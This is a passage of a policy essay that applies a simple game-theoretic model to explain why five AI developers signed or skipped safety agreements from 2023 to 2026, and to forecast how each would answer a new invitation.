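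In practice, *d* and *g* probably rise together, because most customers one company loses go to its rival. If the two are equal, the threshold is (*c* + *d*) / *b*. In the example, it is 0.5 when *d* and *g* are both 3, and it reaches 1 when they are both 8. The harder the companies compete for customers, the more confident each needs to be that the other will join.

### Promises that depend on a rival

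A conditional commitment takes effect only if named others make it too. Suppose one company promises to wait sixty days if its rival does. If the rival waits, the company gets *b* − *c*, whereas it would have got *g* by staying out. If the rival doesn't, the promise never takes effect and the company gets zero, the same as if it had stayed out.

The company now compares *p*(*b* − *c*) with *pg*. As long as the rival has some chance of joining, *p* cancels out, and joining is at least as good as not joining when *b* − *c* is at least *g*. With the original numbers, *b* − *c* is 8 and *g* is 1, so the company would make the promise even if it gave its rival only one chance in ten of joining. If *g* were 9, it would still refuse, because the condition protects it from waiting alone but it could gain more by letting its rival wait alone.

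That gain disappears if the rival's promise is conditional too. If a company stays out, its rival no longer has to keep the promise, so the company gets zero instead of *g*. Joining is then the better choice whenever *b* is greater than *c*, even if *g* is 9. Making both promises conditional can therefore bring in companies that would never join an ordinary agreement.

Anthropic and OpenAI took a partial step in the first half of 2026 by endorsing conditional pauses. Without a defined trigger or someone to judge whether it has been met, each could wait indefinitely for the other to pause first. Treaties often deal with this problem by specifying which countries must ratify before the treaty takes effect, but then one holdout can block everyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and nearly thirty years later it had still not entered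 into force.

A conditional promise is also useful only if a company can tell whether its rival is complying. In the model, *p* is the chance that the rival adopts the safeguard, and a signature is imperfect evidence that it will. xAI signed in Seoul but later published a framework whose numerical limits were optional. A rival that had made its promise conditional on xAI's would have had trouble deciding whether xAI had met the condition.

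Replacing a firm promise with a conditional one also has a downside for the public that the company's own payoffs don't include. The public gets at least one careful developer if Anthropic pauses regardless of its competitors, but may get none if Anthropic pauses only when they do. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had this worry about the weaker pledges of 2026, and nothing in the model is a reason to dismiss it.

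Companies can get some of the same protection informally by signing together. Zuckerberg circulated a draft of the White House accord before the September lunch, so each executive probably arrived with a fairly good idea of who else would sign.

### Earlier research on AI races

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, studied the same problem when all three worked at OpenAI. They argued that competition could lead companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would prefer, and identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four of these correspond closely to the model:

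- Trust between developers raises *p*.
- Larger shared gains from cooperation raise *b*.
- Limited losses for a company whose cooperation nobody returns mean a low *c* + *d*.
- Limited gains from exploiting a cooperative rival mean a low *g*.

Their fifth factor is a heavy shared loss if nobody cooperates. The model sets the result of no cooperation at zero, so a heavier loss means a larger *b*.

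Askell and colleagues mostly treated companies as if they cared only about profit. They found this implausible but used it as a worst case, and warned that treating companies this way could be self-fulfilling. In the model, a company that assumes the worst of its rival lowers its estimate of *p*. It may then stay out, which gives the rival good reason to assume the worst of it.

They also doubted that being first is always an advantage. A company that arrives later can learn from the leader's research and may face clearer regulation. If so, *d* and *g* could be small even in what looks like a fierce race. OpenAI's behaviour offers some support for this. The Associated Press reports that the company halted the rollout of a new model the day before the White House accord, and that Altman told CNBC that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". With the illustrative numbers,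 a company that holds back alone loses 5, so it would never do this. Either a short delay does OpenAI fairly little harm, or caution benefits a developer somewhat whether or not its rivals are careful.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that race to build the first transformative AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other.

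That need not conflict with the case for outside inspection, which helps companies trust one another, because the information can be of different kinds. A developer has more reason to keep its safeguards if it learns that a rival has kept its own, but may be tempted to drop them if it learns that the rival is slightly ahead. An evaluator could therefore confirm that a company ran its tests and acted on them without telling competitors how capable its unreleased models are.

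### What the two-company model leaves out

The number of companies matters a great deal. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each decides independently, and anything short of full participation is as bad as joining alone. For the developer to join, the chance that all four rivals join must be at least 42%, which requires each to be about 80% likely to join. These assumptions are too strict, because a safeguard that four out of five companies adopt still does some good, and companies watch one another before deciding. But the calculation shows why a condition that includes Chinese developers is so much harder to meet than one that names two American companies.

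The companies in the model are also identical. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when the runner-up is far behind. When several developers are close together, they all have more reason to hurry, and a developer trying to catch up may value a rival's delay more than its own safety record.

Companies also meet repeatedly. One that stays out in September may want its rivals' cooperation in November, so refusing can hurt it more than if they met only once. Besides joining or staying out, a company can sign and not comply. If nobody can detect this, it gets much of the benefit of staying out along with the credit for joining.

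Finally, *b* covers only what the company itself gains. Askell and colleagues use the example of faulty brakes, which can injure pedestrians as well as the people in the car. A developer may reasonably conclude that a safeguard isn't worth its cost to the company, even when the benefit to everyone else would easily justify that cost.

### Who has signed what

The table shows how the five developers responded to six agreements. Alphabet signs as Google. "Not listed" means only that a company is missing from the published list of signatories.

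| Agreement | OpenAI | Alphabet | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| European code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed in part | Signed |
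| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Signed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Signed |

Only one of the thirty entries is an outright refusal, and five of the eight "not listed" entries are weak evidence of reluctance. xAI and Mistral were months old in 2023 and probably did not qualify for the Forum in early 2025. The Washington lunch was for American companies, and Mistral is French. The useful evidence of reluctance is Meta's refusal, xAI's partial signature and the absence of three companies in Paris. These five entries are too few to separate six explanations reliably, but they can show that some fit badly.

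The absences in Paris may partly reflect who took part in the earlier talks. Macron had hosted a working lunch on AI at the G7 summit in Evian that June. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, lists nine AI companies whose heads were due to attend: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. All but Google DeepMind are on Stanciuc's list of companies that signed the Paris Call five months later. Chan does not list Meta or xAI among the lunch guests.

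The UN Security Council meeting in September fits the same pattern. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke there, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), and all three companies later signed in Paris. Meta and xAI may therefore never have been close to signing, or even involved in the discussions. If so, their absence is weaker evidence that they refused, but Google's absence is harder to explain.

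### The convener's power and the cost of the text

A convener with power over a company can penalize it for staying out. A penalty of *f* lowers the threshold in the model to (*c* + *d* − *f*) / (*b* + *d* − *g*). With *g* at 9, a penalty of 2 lowers the threshold from 1.25 to 0.75, so a company that would never have joined might now do so.

The White House accord fits this explanation best. Chan reports that in June 2026 the US government barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced Anthropic to suspend both models for every customer. Any developer at the September lunch knew the host could disrupt its business. All four American companies in the table signed, including Meta and xAI, which have joined fewer agreements than the other two.

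The administration then secured further commitments from the companies. The accord had no deadlines when they signed it, but the White House published some on 3 December, after its Super Intelligence Force had met the six signatories (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

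The officials at the meeting included Andrew Ferguson, the competition regulator who had doubted the companies' motives for seeking an antitrust exemption. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. But within ten weeks of signing a text with no dates, the companies had accepted some, which suggests that a powerful host can start with an easy promise and make it firmer later.

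Meta's refusal to sign the European code fits the model least well. The European Commission supervises the AI Act and can fine companies that break it, but it had tied little of that power to signing the code. Meta had the same legal duties either way, so by refusing it lost some convenience and goodwill but kept its access to the European market. In the model's terms, *f* was small even though the convener was powerful.

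The light obligations in the Seoul text explain well why all five companies signed it. Each could set its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them. Light obligations may also help explain why so many companies signed the White House accord, since the Associated Press reported that they were already taking some of its measures or had promised to.

The burden of joining is the weakest explanation for Alphabet's absence from the Paris Call. The company had already accepted closer supervision under the European code and an external audit in Washington, so if burden were the deciding factor, Alphabet should have been one of the first to sign.

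The same text can be harder for some companies to sign than for others, though. The Government of the Netherlands' copy of the Paris Call records a consensus on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". A company that wants a regulator gives up nothing by signing that. Zuckerberg had just helped to block a regulator, so signing would have contradicted his position at home. This could explain Meta's absence, but not Alphabet's, since Hassabis had proposed a regulator himself.

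### Open weights and leaders' beliefs

Releasing a model's weights should raise *c*, because the developer can't recall the model. Meta's refusal to sign the European code fits this best, though it fits less well now that Meta keeps its best models closed and has still not signed.

Open weights probably affect a company's ability to keep safety commitments more than its willingness to make them. Mistral releases the weights of its flagship model, but it signed both the European code and the Paris Call. If open weights kept companies out of safety agreements, Mistral should be the most reluctant of the five. Alphabet and xAI keep their best models closed, yet neither signed in Paris.

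A leader who thinks the danger is small will put a low value on *b*. If a chief executive set *b* at 3 instead of 10 in the original example, the threshold would be 1, and the company would join only if it were certain that its rival would join too. If *b* were below 3, the company would never join.

The 2023 extinction statement best supports this explanation, because it imposed no duties and no government was pressing companies to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but no top Meta executive did. OpenAI's later record also fits. Altman told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

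xAI is the worst case. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and backed a slower pace in September 2026, so his stated fears are at least as strong as Altman's. But his company signed only one chapter of the European code and is missing from the Paris Call. Zuckerberg is a counterexample in the other direction, since he worries much less than his competitors and nevertheless drafted the White House accord. Public statements are an unreliable guide to what executives believe, and what they believe does not always determine what their companies sign.

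### Public pressure and rivals' signatures

Public pressure explains when companies sign better than it explains which companies sign. The White House lunch is again the best example. The Associated Press describes its aim as addressing Americans' fears about AI, and voters in both parties were opposing new data centres in their communities. Scribner and colleagues quote Trump telling reporters that if something went wrong, "their companies are at stake". After a summer of break-ins, every developer there had a reason to be seen doing something.

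The Paris Call is the worst example, because three of the four American companies in the table did not sign it, even though public concern had not disappeared in the six weeks since the lunch. OpenAI, which did sign, had disclosed the most serious of the summer's incidents, so it may have felt more pressure than the others. Pressure on a single company does not always work either. Mistral had not published its promised safety framework by June 2026, although two watchdogs had pointed out that it was missing.

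It is harder to tell whether companies follow their rivals, because they sign many of these texts on the same day. The European code is the clearest test, since companies announced their decisions one at a time. Alphabet best fits the pattern of following rivals, as it had published objections to the code but signed after OpenAI and Mistral had committed to it. It may have followed them, or it may have wanted the legal certainty that came with the code.

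Meta fits this explanation worst. It announced its refusal a week after OpenAI had agreed to sign, and it was still missing from the list more than a year later. Once rivals have signed and seem likely to comply, *p* is close to 1, and the decision depends only on how *b* − *c* compares with *g*. By staying out, Meta showed that it preferred its freedom to what it would gain from joining, at least for that text. Neither more reassurance about its rivals nor a promise conditional on theirs would have changed its decision. A text that took effect only if Meta signed might have changed it, but the code could not work that way because the law behind it applied to everyone, whether or not they signed.

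### How each company would probably answer a new invitation

The convener's power and the demands of the text fit the record better than the other four explanations, especially if those demands include giving someone else the right to judge. The expectations below assume a new government-hosted meeting and a text about as demanding as those of 2026. A firm agreement to slow down would be much harder to predict, since none of the five developers has signed one yet.

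OpenAI would almost certainly attend and very probably sign. It has signed all six agreements in the table, in Europe as well as the United States, although some were considerably more burdensome than others. Its participation is less certain when a single competitor convenes the meeting. OpenAI did not publicly accept Anthropic's invitation in June 2026, though it later helped plan a joint standards body with Anthropic and Google. It seems to prefer meetings that a government hosts or that it helps run.

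Alphabet would very probably attend and would probably sign. It has signed five of the six texts, including the whole European code, which is the hardest to reconcile with a general dislike of oversight. Confidence in this forecast should be only moderate, because none of the six explanations accounts for Alphabet's absence in Paris. Confidence would be higher if the US government supported the text.

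Meta is also likely to attend. It came to Bletchley, Seoul and both White House meetings in the late summer of 2026. Whether it signs probably depends on who would judge its compliance. It would probably accept a text that left that judgment to its own board and auditors, but probably not one that gave a public authority a say over its models. Confidence in this pattern is moderate because the evidence is one refusal, one absence and Meta's slowness to let the US government review its models. Meta now sells access to closed models, so European approval may become more valuable to it. Persuading it to accept a slowdown would be much harder while it is trying to catch up.

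xAI is the hardest to predict. Musk would probably come if the American president invited him, and might well sign if his rivals did. For an invitation from Europe or an international body, the record supports little more than a guess. xAI accepted the Seoul commitments and the safety chapter of the European code, but it rejected the rest of the code and did not sign in Paris. Even a signature would be weak evidence of what it would do next, given how it handled its safety framework.

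Mistral would probably attend and sign if a European government were the host. It signed in Seoul and in Paris, and it was the first leading developer to agree to the European code. Confidence that it would sign is fairly high, but confidence that it would comply is low because it lacks a safety framework. There is almost no evidence about how it would answer an American invitation. It does not seem to have said anything publicly about slowing AI development, and as a smaller company with less capable models, it could reasonably fear that the companies ahead of it would set the limits to suit themselves.
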